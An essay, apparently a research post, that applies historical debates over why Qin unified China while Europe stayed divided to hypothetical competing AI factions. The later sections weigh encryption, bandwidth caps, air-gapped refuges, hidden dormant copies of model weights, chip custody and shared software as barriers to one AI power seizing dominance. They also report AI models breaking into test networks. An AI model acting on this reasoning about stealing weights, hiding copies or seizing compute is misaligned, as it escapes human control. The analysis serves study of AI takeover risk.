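Qin built its tax system and bureaucracy while fighting rival states, and for most of that struggle it was not the strongest. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), by the political scientist Victoria Hui, compares China from 656 to 221 BCE with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Both regions had independent states that fought often and formed alliances, but only China's ended up under one ruler. Hui thinks this depended heavily on how rulers raised armies and treated their rivals. Hui expanded the comparison into a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005).

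Theorists of international relations usually give two reasons why nobody should be able to conquer a whole system of states. Weaker states join forces against the strongest, and each new conquest takes more resources and yields less than the last. Hui accepts both but argues that a conqueror can get around them by playing enemies off against each other, using deception and brutality, and carrying out what she calls self-strengthening reforms, which raise men and money by building up the state's own administration. She contrasts these reforms with self-weakening expedients, such as hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices, which produce an army quickly but leave the ruler dependent on contractors, lenders and officeholders.

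### Why balancing failed against Qin

For more than three centuries, balancing worked in China much as it later did in Europe. An alliance led by the state of Qi stopped Chu, the first great power of the south, in 656 BCE, and Jin stopped it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, then overreached and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473. In the fourth century Wei became the leading power and tried to subdue its neighbours, but Qi defeated it twice. Qin had meanwhile lost a large area west of the Yellow River to Wei.

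From 356 BCE Qin copied its rivals' reforms and took them further. Appointed officials replaced nobles, and a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages let the court reach individual households. The state gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. It rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Between 356 and 221 BCE it started 51 of 95 such wars, and it won 47 of those 51.

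These 51 attacks led to only eight allied responses. One reason is that Qin's six main rivals wanted each other's land. They fought among themselves in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were busy. An adviser told Qin's king that an alliance against Qin was impractical because "even blood brothers fight over money".

It was also unclear whom the alliance should oppose. Qi had been the leading power since 341, and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Qin then turned the other states' fears against Qi, and in 284 an alliance crushed Qi. That was successful balancing, but it removed the state that could best have led the resistance to Qin.

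When alliances against Qin did form, Qin broke them up. In 312 BC, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu agreed but received only 6 *li*. Chu's king was furious and attacked Qin twice, losing badly without help from Qi. In 260, Qin defeated Zhao, the last rival with a comparable army, after bribing Zhao's officials to have a capable general dismissed. In 247, an alliance led by a general from Wei drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

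Qin's victories also made later ones easier. It took nearby land first and used it as a base for the next campaign, which reduced the problem of distance. Killing captured soldiers in large numbers made it harder for the losers to recover. By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Han and Wei were so demoralised that they gave up land without fighting.

The final campaign began in 236. Qin's strategist Li Si warned that the other states might recover and form another alliance if Qin kept moving slowly, so Qin switched to rapid conquest and paid bribes to keep them divided. All six states fell between 230 and 221. They already had working administrations, so Qin could turn them into prefectures instead of building a new government.

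### Why balancing succeeded in Europe

France might have followed a similar path. During the Hundred Years' War, Charles VII sharply raised taxes and, in 1445, created Europe's first standing army. But he also kept mercenary infantry and continued to sell offices. When his successors invaded Italy in 1494, they and their Habsburg rivals relied on these easier methods.

The consequences help explain why neither side could dominate Europe. Mercenaries expected monthly pay, while taxes came in slowly throughout the year. Rulers borrowed to cover the gap, and lenders demanded control of future taxes as security, so rulers began the next war with less revenue. Unpaid troops mutinied. Rulers could not easily change course, because they would have had to repay the loans and compensate people who had bought offices. They won battles but struggled to hold what they conquered, and many wars changed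 little. The losers survived to join the next coalition. Hui calls the result a balance of relative weaknesses.

The French Revolution ended many of these arrangements and introduced universal conscription. Napoleon came much closer to dominating Europe, but half of the 600,000 men he sent into Russia came from allies, who could desert him. Qin reportedly raised as many from its own population to invade Chu, although France probably had more people than all the warring states combined. Napoleon also faced Britain, which could borrow cheaply and pay other states to fight him. The new French army was obviously dangerous and alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's reforms had looked like improvements on what its neighbours were already doing.

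Some scholars object that balancing against Napoleon was weak and that he ruined himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule a whole continent must eventually attack neutrals and former friends. Success depends on the order of these attacks and on keeping the other states from uniting in the meantime.

### Objections to Hui's account

In *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, a review of Hui's book, Castro objects that power is relative. If every state reforms, the reforms should cancel out, and a system of strong states should be no easier to conquer than a system of weak ones. It might even be harder, because weak states are tempting targets. Castro also doubts that reform could have made the Swiss cantons masters of Europe.

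Reforms need not cancel out, because they can affect what happens after a war as well as who wins it. Suppose two states each hold ten provinces, every war transfers one province from the loser to the winner, and each side always has an even chance of winning. Each state then has a 50 percent chance of ending up with everything, and one of them is certain to do so eventually, after 100 wars on average. If instead neither state can govern what it captures, so every peace treaty returns the province, the odds in each war are the same but no empire ever forms. Reforms throughout a system can therefore make an empire more likely without favouring any particular state.

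Castro's charge of circular reasoning is harder to answer. He argues that Hui explains domination by self-strengthening but ultimately judges whether a state strengthened itself by whether it came to dominate. The charge is not wholly fair, because conscription and direct taxation can be observed before anyone wins. But Hui counts most royal borrowing as self-weakening and Britain's public debt as self-strengthening, on the grounds that Britain built a stronger administration to raise money directly from its people. That distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Britain had not also won.

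Castro also thinks Hui neglects sovereignty, the shared idea that states have a right to exist. He doubts that a state as small as Luxembourg would have survived next to Qin in northern China. Hui agrees that European rulers rarely slaughtered each other's defeated armies, but suggests they may have held back partly because they needed their enemies as future allies. Sovereignty did not protect Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves in the eighteenth century.

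The Chinese evidence is uncertain too. Pines (2016), in *Review of Zhao Dingxin. The Confucian-Legalist State*, rejects the claim that massacres had left Qin's neighbours short of people by 256 BCE. He cites a Qin text from about 250–240 BCE that describes Wei and Han as so crowded that more than half their people lived in caves dug into the banks of rivers and ponds. This weakens Hui's argument that mass killing kept the losers from recovering, although trained soldiers are harder to replace than civilians.

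Pines also warns that Sima Qian, the Han historian whom scholars often rely on for this period, worked mainly from Qin's incomplete records. A recently published bamboo manuscript describes large fifth-century wars that his history omits, so Hui's count of 161 earlier wars may be too low. The change in Qin's behaviour after 356 is probably real, since Qin's records are less likely to omit its own wars than those of other states.

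### When giving in is the better choice

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that other warring states also introduced conscription, irrigation projects and land registration, which makes it harder to credit Qin's victory to its reforms alone. They put more weight on northern China's productive core region, and argue that once one state held it, weaker states had good reason to bandwagon, or side with it. They suspect that balancing against the strongest state was never a Nash equilibrium in China. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

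Suppose, for example, that one strong state threatens two weaker ones, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the war. A weak state that resists and loses gets nothing, while one that gives in keeps something worth half as much as independence, such as titles and estates for its ruler. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent.

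| Strength of the strong state and the two weaker ones | Chance if both resist | Chance if one resists alone | Best choice for each weaker state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 and 30 | 60% | 43% | Resist if the other does, otherwise give in |
| 80, 10 and 10 | 20% | 11% | Give in, whatever the other does |

When strength is spread among several states, balancing and bandwagoning are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the weaker states trust each other. Bribery and rumours can decide the outcome. When one state is dominant, trust makes no difference.

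Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use the Three Kingdoms as their example. Shu and Wu allied against Wei, the northern kingdom, but held it off only until it regained its strength. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and the Jin dynasty, which replaced Wei, conquered Wu in 280.

This supports the claim that a coalition could not hold out against the north forever. It is weaker evidence of bandwagoning, because Wu and Shu fought on for decades. Their rulers may have valued independence far more than anything Wei could offer. If giving in were worth only a tenth as much as independence, even the weak states in the second row would do better to resist.

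The geographic reply also fits the Three Kingdoms better than the rise of Qin. In 356 BCE no state held the whole northern core. Qin attacked from outside the Central Plain, and Wei and Han, which lay partly on it, were among its earliest victims. The balance of strength in 356 was closer to the first row of the table, where an alliance could have worked. Because the other states had also reformed, several of them could plausibly have won. Wei led until 341, Qi was the strongest for decades after that, and Zhao could still fight Qin to a standstill in 262–260.

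Hui thinks the outcome stayed open until the alliance of 247 collapsed, more than a century after Qin began its reforms. That date may be slightly too late, since she also says the six rivals together could no longer match Qin after 257. A weaker side can win a campaign, as the alliance did, without much chance of winning the war. Still, the geographic argument seems to explain the last few decades of Qin's rise much better than the first hundred years.

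### A particular winner or any winner

If history could restart many times from the same date, a contingent outcome would fail to occur in a substantial share of the repetitions. Whether Qin's unification of China was contingent therefore depends on the starting date, since Qin's chances were much better in 236 BCE than in 356 BCE.

How much chance mattered also depends on whether the outcome to be explained is Qin's victory or China's unification. Suppose it was certain in 356 that one of the seven main states would eventually unite China, and each was equally likely to do it. Qin would have had only a 14 percent chance. Much of Hui's most vivid evidence, including the false promise to Chu and the dismissed generals, concerns Qin's chance of winning. If Qin's tricks had failed and Qi or Zhao had united China instead, the contrast with Europe would be the same.

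The long series of failures before Qin is Hui's better evidence that unity itself was uncertain. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei all tried to dominate the system and failed, over a period longer than the one between Charles V and Napoleon. But by the end of that period the surviving states had become larger and better organised, so the next attempt was more likely to succeed.

In the fractured-land simulation, unification starts on different plains in different runs, but China still unites. This suggests that chance had more influence on who united China than on whether anyone did. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe the rise of a dominant state as "neither fluke nor destiny". But the simulation has no alliances, so it leaves out the diplomacy that Hui emphasises.

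The same distinction applies to Europe. A lucky battle might have helped one would-be emperor, but France's return to mercenaries and loans affected every ruler who copied it. If Charles VII's successors had kept building up the army and tax system, and their rivals had followed, the chance of some European empire might have been higher for centuries. France's decision is therefore a better candidate for a turning point than any single battle, although kings who had inherited no Roman tax system had strong reasons to borrow.

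### What can be learned from the evidence

The fact that China united and Europe did not is, by itself, compatible with pure luck, because two regions are a very small sample. If every region had a 50 percent chance of ending up united, regardless of its geography and institutions, two regions would still have different outcomes half the time.

China's repeated reunifications look like much stronger evidence. If each had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, six successes in a row would happen only 1.6 percent of the time. But they were not independent. Hui notes that Qin's administration made it much easier for the Han to rebuild the empire after Qin collapsed, and later dynasties inherited the ideal of unity as well. Suppose the first success had a 50 percent chance but raised the chance of each later one to 90 percent. The probability of six in a row would then be

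0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

A run of six could therefore follow fairly easily from one lucky start, even though it seemed almost impossible without a permanent cause. Geography may still have mattered, but the later reunifications add less evidence for it than their number suggests.

Turchin argues that an explanation based on something unique to Europe can't be tested, because Europe has countless unique features and nothing shows which ones mattered. To be testable, a theory has to make predictions about other places. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, cites a study of eight historical systems, including ancient Greece, India and Mesoamerica, that found weak balancing against hegemony in all of them. This is good evidence that balancing is not automatic, but it does not settle whether Europe's balancing worked because of its rulers'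 weaknesses or because its terrain produced several states of similar size.

Simulated histories are independent repetitions, since no run inherits anything from another. If China unites in all 30 runs, the chance of failure under the model's rules is probably below about 10 percent. More runs would narrow that range, but they couldn't correct a mistake in the rules. To test Hui's argument, researchers could use a simpler model, with perhaps seven states instead of thousands of cells, and let the states choose allies, break promises and reform. They could then run it with Chinese geography and European methods of raising armies, and again with European geography and Chinese methods. If China still united when its states hired mercenaries and sold offices, that would be strong evidence against Hui's explanation.

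### Reading unity back into Chinese history

The historian Hugh Clark objects to an assumption behind all of these tests, that China is one region whose natural outcome was either unity or division. He criticises teleological history, which treats the present as the goal toward which the past was moving. Historians of China have long treated unity as normal and division as an interruption, a habit he traces to eleventh-century scholars, who wrote after the Song dynasty had ended a period of chaos. He argues that unity was the aberration until the Sui and Tang dynasties.

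That claim depends on the starting date. The Qin and Han dynasties cover about 54 percent of the period from 221 BCE to 589 CE, even if every year of their rule counts as united. From 656 BCE, where Hui's comparison begins, the share falls to about 35 percent. Clark is right about the longer period, but unity looks normal almost by definition if the count starts with the first emperor.

His more important evidence is that people at the time did not always expect or want unity. When the Qin empire fell, one of its generals, Zhao Tuo, made himself king of Southern Yue, adopted local customs and expanded into northern Vietnam instead of marching north. The Han did not regain full control there until the late second century BCE. In the fifth century CE, the courts of northern and southern China saw each other as culturally distinct, and the southern courts had little interest in restoring the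 Han empire. When the Tang dynasty collapsed, the south split into kingdoms that largely followed old regional lines, and most were content to stay independent.

Clark concludes that China could have become a northern empire joined to the grasslands and a southern one built around maritime trade. He shows convincingly that southern rulers could govern separate states and were often happy to. But those states also had to survive, and one ambitious neighbour is enough to start a war. The renewed drive for reunification in the sixth century came from the north. To show that lasting division was likely, Clark would need evidence that the southern states could have kept stopping northern armies, or that northern rulers could have lost interest in the south.

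Hui recommends avoiding some of this hindsight with a method from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who advised scholars to begin at an early date and follow every state forward, including those that disappeared. The fractured-land simulation partly does this by starting with thousands of independent cells. But it measures unity within an area that researchers chose because it eventually united, which could make China look special merely because of how the area was chosen. The simulated empire often stops near those borders even though no rule makes it stop there, so the choice of area probably doesn't fully explain the result.

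Turchin agrees with Clark that unity should not be the default. He regards China's unity as the exception that needs explaining, but attributes it to the steppe rather than chance. In his review of Scheidel, he also notes that large empires kept forming in the Middle East for millennia after Assyria fell, and formed less continuously in South Asia. Other regions therefore had large empires repeatedly, but China's returned with exceptional regularity. If chance alone were responsible, regions with recurring empires should be scattered at random across Eurasia, but they tend to lie near the steppe.

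## What could serve as mountains and distance between AI factions

Mountains, seas and grassland shaped empires because armies had to march, ride or sail, and had to eat on the way. An attack over a computer network involves none of this, so AI factions would need some other barrier to stay separate. Most of the parallels below are inferences from the history, though the programmer Vitalik Buterin has made a related argument about geography and digital defence.

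An AI faction would depend on two main assets, model weights and compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Compute is the processing power that specialised chips provide for training and running AI systems. A faction would need both, because a model cannot run without compute and compute is of little use to the faction without good weights.

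If one faction steals a copy of another's model weights, both have the model. This would help keep rivals evenly matched, as the spread of gun designs did in Hoffman's account of Europe. Compute is more like farmland, because a chip running one faction's models can't run another's at the same time. A faction that captures compute grows stronger and its rival weaker, which makes the next capture easier. Barriers around compute should therefore help several factions survive, while barriers around weights may mostly preserve the leader's advantage.

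### Raising the cost of attack

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each binary digit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, so a defender can make guessing hopeless with very little extra computation. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. By comparison, rugged ground in the fractured-land simulation makes only two wars in three end in stalemate.

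Attackers therefore usually look for a way around the encryption. Access control, the checks on who can use a system, depends on passwords, ordinary software and people, all of which are easier to exploit than encryption. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

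An owner can change a password or a key in minutes, but replacing the mathematics behind an encryption scheme takes years because the scheme is built into so many devices. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to new schemes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the ability to switch schemes quickly is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one of them.

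Encryption can also fail retroactively, because a new way to break a scheme can expose messages that someone recorded ten years ago. A new mountain road, by contrast, helps only armies that march after it is built. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

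### Weakening force with distance

A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it can reach the far side of the world in a tenth of a second. A harmful command does as much damage there as it would nearby, so Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient is close to zero for attacks over a network.

Limiting bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, restores some of the effect of distance. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Stealing them over a link that carries a billion bits a second takes a little over two hours. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at ten million bits a second, it takes more than nine days, which gives the owner much longer to notice. The cap does little against sabotage, since a command to delete something is tiny. An intruder can also remove the cap by taking over the equipment that enforces it.

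Bandwidth and delay probably do more to limit how a faction can use compute it has captured. The thousands of chips that train a large model constantly exchange results, so they work best close together on very fast links. A faction that seized chips scattered across many countries could run many copies of its models but would struggle to combine the chips for one large training run. Better methods of training over slow links would weaken this barrier.

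### Refuge

The simplest digital refuge is a system with no connection to any outside network. To reach it, an attacker needs an insider, an infected device that someone carries in, or a component tampered with before delivery. Such attacks are hard but possible. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet. Isolation also makes it harder for a faction to trade, gather news or coordinate with allies.

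Physical custody of hardware is the closest thing to real terrain. A data centre is in a fixed place behind locked doors, and a faction that is better at hacking still can't walk in. Its guards can cut the power, although a faction might bribe or deceive them. Custody can change in a day if a government sends in police, but building a replacement data centre takes much longer.

An AI faction that lost all its chips could survive as a file on a hidden disk, inactive until someone gave it compute. Such a copy could help restore a fallen hegemon. China's dynasties were easier to rebuild because tax registers and trained officials outlasted them. An AI hegemon could leave behind something even more complete, its own weights, and its successor might then need only compute. Copies would also let defeated rivals return, so they do not clearly favour either unity or division.

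### Incompatible systems and legal borders

Software written for one kind of chip or operating system often fails on another, so a tool that breaks into one faction's machines may be useless against a rival's. Incompatibility also makes captured machines harder to use, much as the European kings in Hui's account won battles but struggled to hold what they conquered. This barrier is probably weakening, because AI systems that write software well can also translate it.

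States enforce legal borders through people and property. A state can forbid a company to export chips, send data abroad or host a foreign model, and can fine or jail those who disobey. These powers restrain a faction as long as the faction depends on owners, suppliers or staff within the state's reach. New laws usually take months or years, though an emergency order can take effect immediately.

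The barriers differ in who can change them and how far a single failure spreads. The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Barrier | Who can change it | How fast | Can one flaw open it everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Standard-setters, or anyone who finds a weakness | An attack may work at once, but replacement takes years | Yes, wherever the scheme is in use |
| Access control | The owner, or an intruder with the owner's powers | Minutes | Yes, if rivals run the same software |
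| Bandwidth limits | The network's operator | Seconds | Yes, if rivals use the same equipment |
| Disconnection | Anyone with control of the site | Minutes | Rarely, but a shared supplier could be a way in |
| Physical custody | Guards, owners and governments | Hours to seize, years to rebuild | No |
| Incompatibility | Programmers, including AI systems | Days to months | No |
| Legal borders | Legislatures, courts and police | Days to years | No |

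Unlike the Alps, which no ruler in the period could remove, each barrier in this table can be changed by someone, and in several cases that could be the attacker.

### When rivals run the same software

Digital barriers can all fall together, whereas an army that crossed the Alps still had to cross the Pyrenees to reach Spain. Suppose there are ten factions, and an enemy has a 10 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in each one's systems this year. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten factions fall is one in ten billion. If they all run the same software and share every flaw, the chance is one in ten. On average, one faction falls in either case, but shared software makes it far more likely that one attacker could defeat them all at once.

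Factions could reduce the risk of failing together by using different software, but maintaining separate systems takes more resources. Shared software also has more users with a reason to look for its flaws, and all of them can benefit from the repairs. If ten factions working together could cut the yearly chance of a fatal flaw from 10 percent to 1 percent, each would be safer with the shared system. But the chance of losing all ten at once would also be 1 percent, far higher than with separate systems. A faction that cares only about its own survival might therefore choose the shared software, even though separate systems would do more to preserve polycentrism.

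### Buterin's argument from Switzerland and upland Asia

Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a late-2023 essay that free societies do best where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland. According to Unchained's summary, the mountains made it hard for the country's small communities to attack one another or for outsiders to attack them, which helped keep power local. Another example is Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott found peoples who had long stayed outside the control of lowland states. Buterin treats the open steppe as the opposite case. He thinks the best conditions combine easy voluntary trade with difficult invasion, as in Switzerland and some island states.

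The digital counterparts he proposed in 2023 include hardened operating systems, small secure chips inside phones, blockchains (shared records that no single operator controls), and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove to a website that they are a citizen of a country without revealing who they are.

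Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), calls for speeding up technologies that help defenders and spread power widely. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. The fractured-land simulation gives some support to this, since one state takes over soonest on flat, productive ground.

The history in earlier sections supports the claim about freedom less well. Mountains sheltered the Swiss, but they also sheltered the kings of Shu and perhaps the conquerors based at Xian, and the Inca built an empire in the Andes. Encryption would likewise protect a would-be hegemon's plans as well as its neighbours' secrets. Buterin anticipates part of this objection. He wants defence of the Swiss kind and explicitly rejects the castles of feudal lords, so he favours tools that ordinary users can run without a powerful protector. That is a sensible test for a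 technology, but by using it he concedes that easy defence is not enough and that it also matters who can afford it.

Two of his 2025 proposals would affect AI factions more directly. One would make owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone with a large computer system a reason to secure it. He admits that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of such a catastrophe.

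His other proposal is a way to pause AI for a year or two by cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would apply to every device or to none, so nobody could keep one faction running while stopping the rest. But this also creates a shared weakness, because a flaw in the secure part of the chip could disable the pause everywhere, and any one of the three bodies could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

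### Does attack or defence gain?

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that cyberspace has no single balance between attack and defence, and that the costs and benefits of each depend on the two opponents, their goals and the skill of their organisations. This challenges the common assumption that networks favour attackers because a defender has to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

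Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a different question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019): what happens when both sides invest more? They found that extra investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and that attacker and defender search independently, each finding any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not fixed it. If the defender fixes a share q of the flaws it finds in time, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

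1 − [1 − p(1 − qp)]¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes all it finds | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes half in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

In the middle column, better searching for flaws first helps the attacker and then the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. In the last column, the defender never recovers. Powerful AI on both sides therefore helps defenders only if they install fixes about as quickly as they find flaws.

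Repairs are currently the harder part. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. One plausible reason is that an attacker loses little when an automated tool makes a mistake, while a defender's tool could shut down a hospital or a bank. Martin reported that software makers were then issuing repairs at record rates, without a matching rise in attacks.

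By late November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using cheap AI models to work faster and on a larger scale against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. This looks much more like the last column of the table than the middle one.

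AI is helping defenders too. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. According to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he pointed out that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Those repairs protect only the machines that install them.

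### How well a hardened network holds

The clearest recent evidence is a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls, without deliberately adding a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

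The test had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better on tests of evasion, where it succeeded about half the time. If evasion also lags behind in real attacks, a defender who watches the network closely, as a rival faction presumably would, could still stop intruders who would get through an unwatched network.

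KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours. Exposing less is a mild form of the disconnection described above, and patching within hours would move a defender towards the middle column of the table.

Machine-checked software is a more ambitious defence. Programmers state precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code always does it. Such a proof rules out whole classes of flaw, so the defender no longer has to find each one before the attacker does. In 2009 a team in Australia completed one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The proof took years of expert work even for a program that small, but AI systems that are good at writing proofs should greatly reduce the work.

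A proof guarantees only the properties stated in it, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. It offers no protection if an employee gives away a password. Still, such proofs are the digital barrier most likely to become stronger as AI improves, while barriers that depend on nobody having found a flaw may become weaker.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Large quantum computers could solve some of the problems used today, so the United States has adopted new encryption standards that should resist them. The main standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit.

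In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published mathematical results on lattices, including a faster quantum attack on certain problems with structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of experts, found that the attack comes nowhere near breaking the new US standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of those standards. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits likewise concluded, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

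The attack matters because, if designers enlarged these schemes in a certain way, security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make it practical. Other results in the same collection of AI research gave people more reason to trust a different barrier, unstructured lattices.

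The panel still recommends moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and developing more varied alternatives even if they are less efficient. An attacker has to break both schemes in a combined pair, so if each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the pair would have a 1 percent chance. Combining schemes is the digital equivalent of adding a second mountain range, and it addresses the problem of shared software described earlier.

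A more serious disclosure followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

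The companies point out that these weaknesses had always been there, so the barrier had seemed solid partly because people didn't know about them. For a time, the few who did know had a secret way past many defences at once, which no medieval king could have had. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too. A faction that found a weakness like this would therefore have a strong reason to use it quickly, before a rival found it or the defenders changed their systems.

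### How much time a barrier buys

In the fractured-land simulation's formula for deciding wars, rugged ground doesn't change the two sides' relative odds of winning, but it triples the average number of wars needed to produce a winner. How much this helps the weaker side depends on how long each war takes.

Suppose, as an illustration, that one faction must win ten decisive contests, one after another, to dominate the rest. Each contest takes one attempt without barriers and an average of three with them. The shortest contest below lasts 5 hours and 18 minutes, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run in the British test.

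| Length of one contest | Time without barriers | Time with barriers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50 years | 150 years | 100 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| 5 hours 18 minutes | 2.2 days | 6.6 days | 4.4 days |

The barriers are equally strong in every row, but they delay an attacker by a century in the first and by less than a week in the last. These figures are not forecasts, because breaking into a simulated network is much easier than defeating a rival faction, and real contests would vary greatly in length. The delays could also be shorter, because software can attack many targets at once, while an army usually has to choose one.

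A delay helps defenders only if it is long enough for them to respond. A century gave European kingdoms time to build fortresses, reform their taxes and learn to form alliances. Twenty days is long enough to repair software, but far too short to replace an encryption standard everywhere, pass most laws or build a data centre. If every response sped up as much as the attacks did, the same barriers would protect weak factions as well as they protected weak kingdoms. AI systems might negotiate an alliance in minutes, but human officials and construction crews won't speed up nearly as much. A faction would therefore need its own chips, electricity and hidden copies before the contests began.

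## Shared infrastructure and the pull toward one AI power

Most AI developers rent their chips. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Google also trains models that compete with Anthropic's. Factions that grew out of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would therefore begin with most of their compute in other companies' data centers.

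If compute has a core region, as China did in the north, whoever holds it might overpower everyone else. Researchers collected the available figures to compare countries and companies, so applying them to AI factions is an inference.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting Chinese-made chips. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found shares of about 75 and 15 percent among the large systems in its dataset. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as any other country has.

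The October estimate gives a Herfindahl index of at least

0.72² + 0.10² ≈ 0.53

The other 18 percent adds very little to the index, raising it to 0.54 at most if no other country has a larger share than China. That is far above Europe's 0.2 in the fractured-land simulation, and close to simulated China's value when one state held the north and part of the south.

The index is much lower if the shares belong to companies instead of countries. Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), or the equivalent of around five million of Nvidia's H100 chips. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American data-centre companies, owned 71 percent between them, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI found in a later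 analysis. If the four besides Google held equal amounts and every other owner was small, the index would be

0.25² + 4 × 0.115² ≈ 0.12

Unequal holdings would raise it somewhat. Compute therefore looks like a region with a hegemon when grouped by location, but like a Europe of medium-sized states when grouped by owner. Which description is better depends on whether the US government can direct the companies on its territory. If military strength were proportional to compute, a ruler of all the chips in the United States would win 72 percent of decisive wars against the rest of the world combined, and Google alone would win 25 percent.

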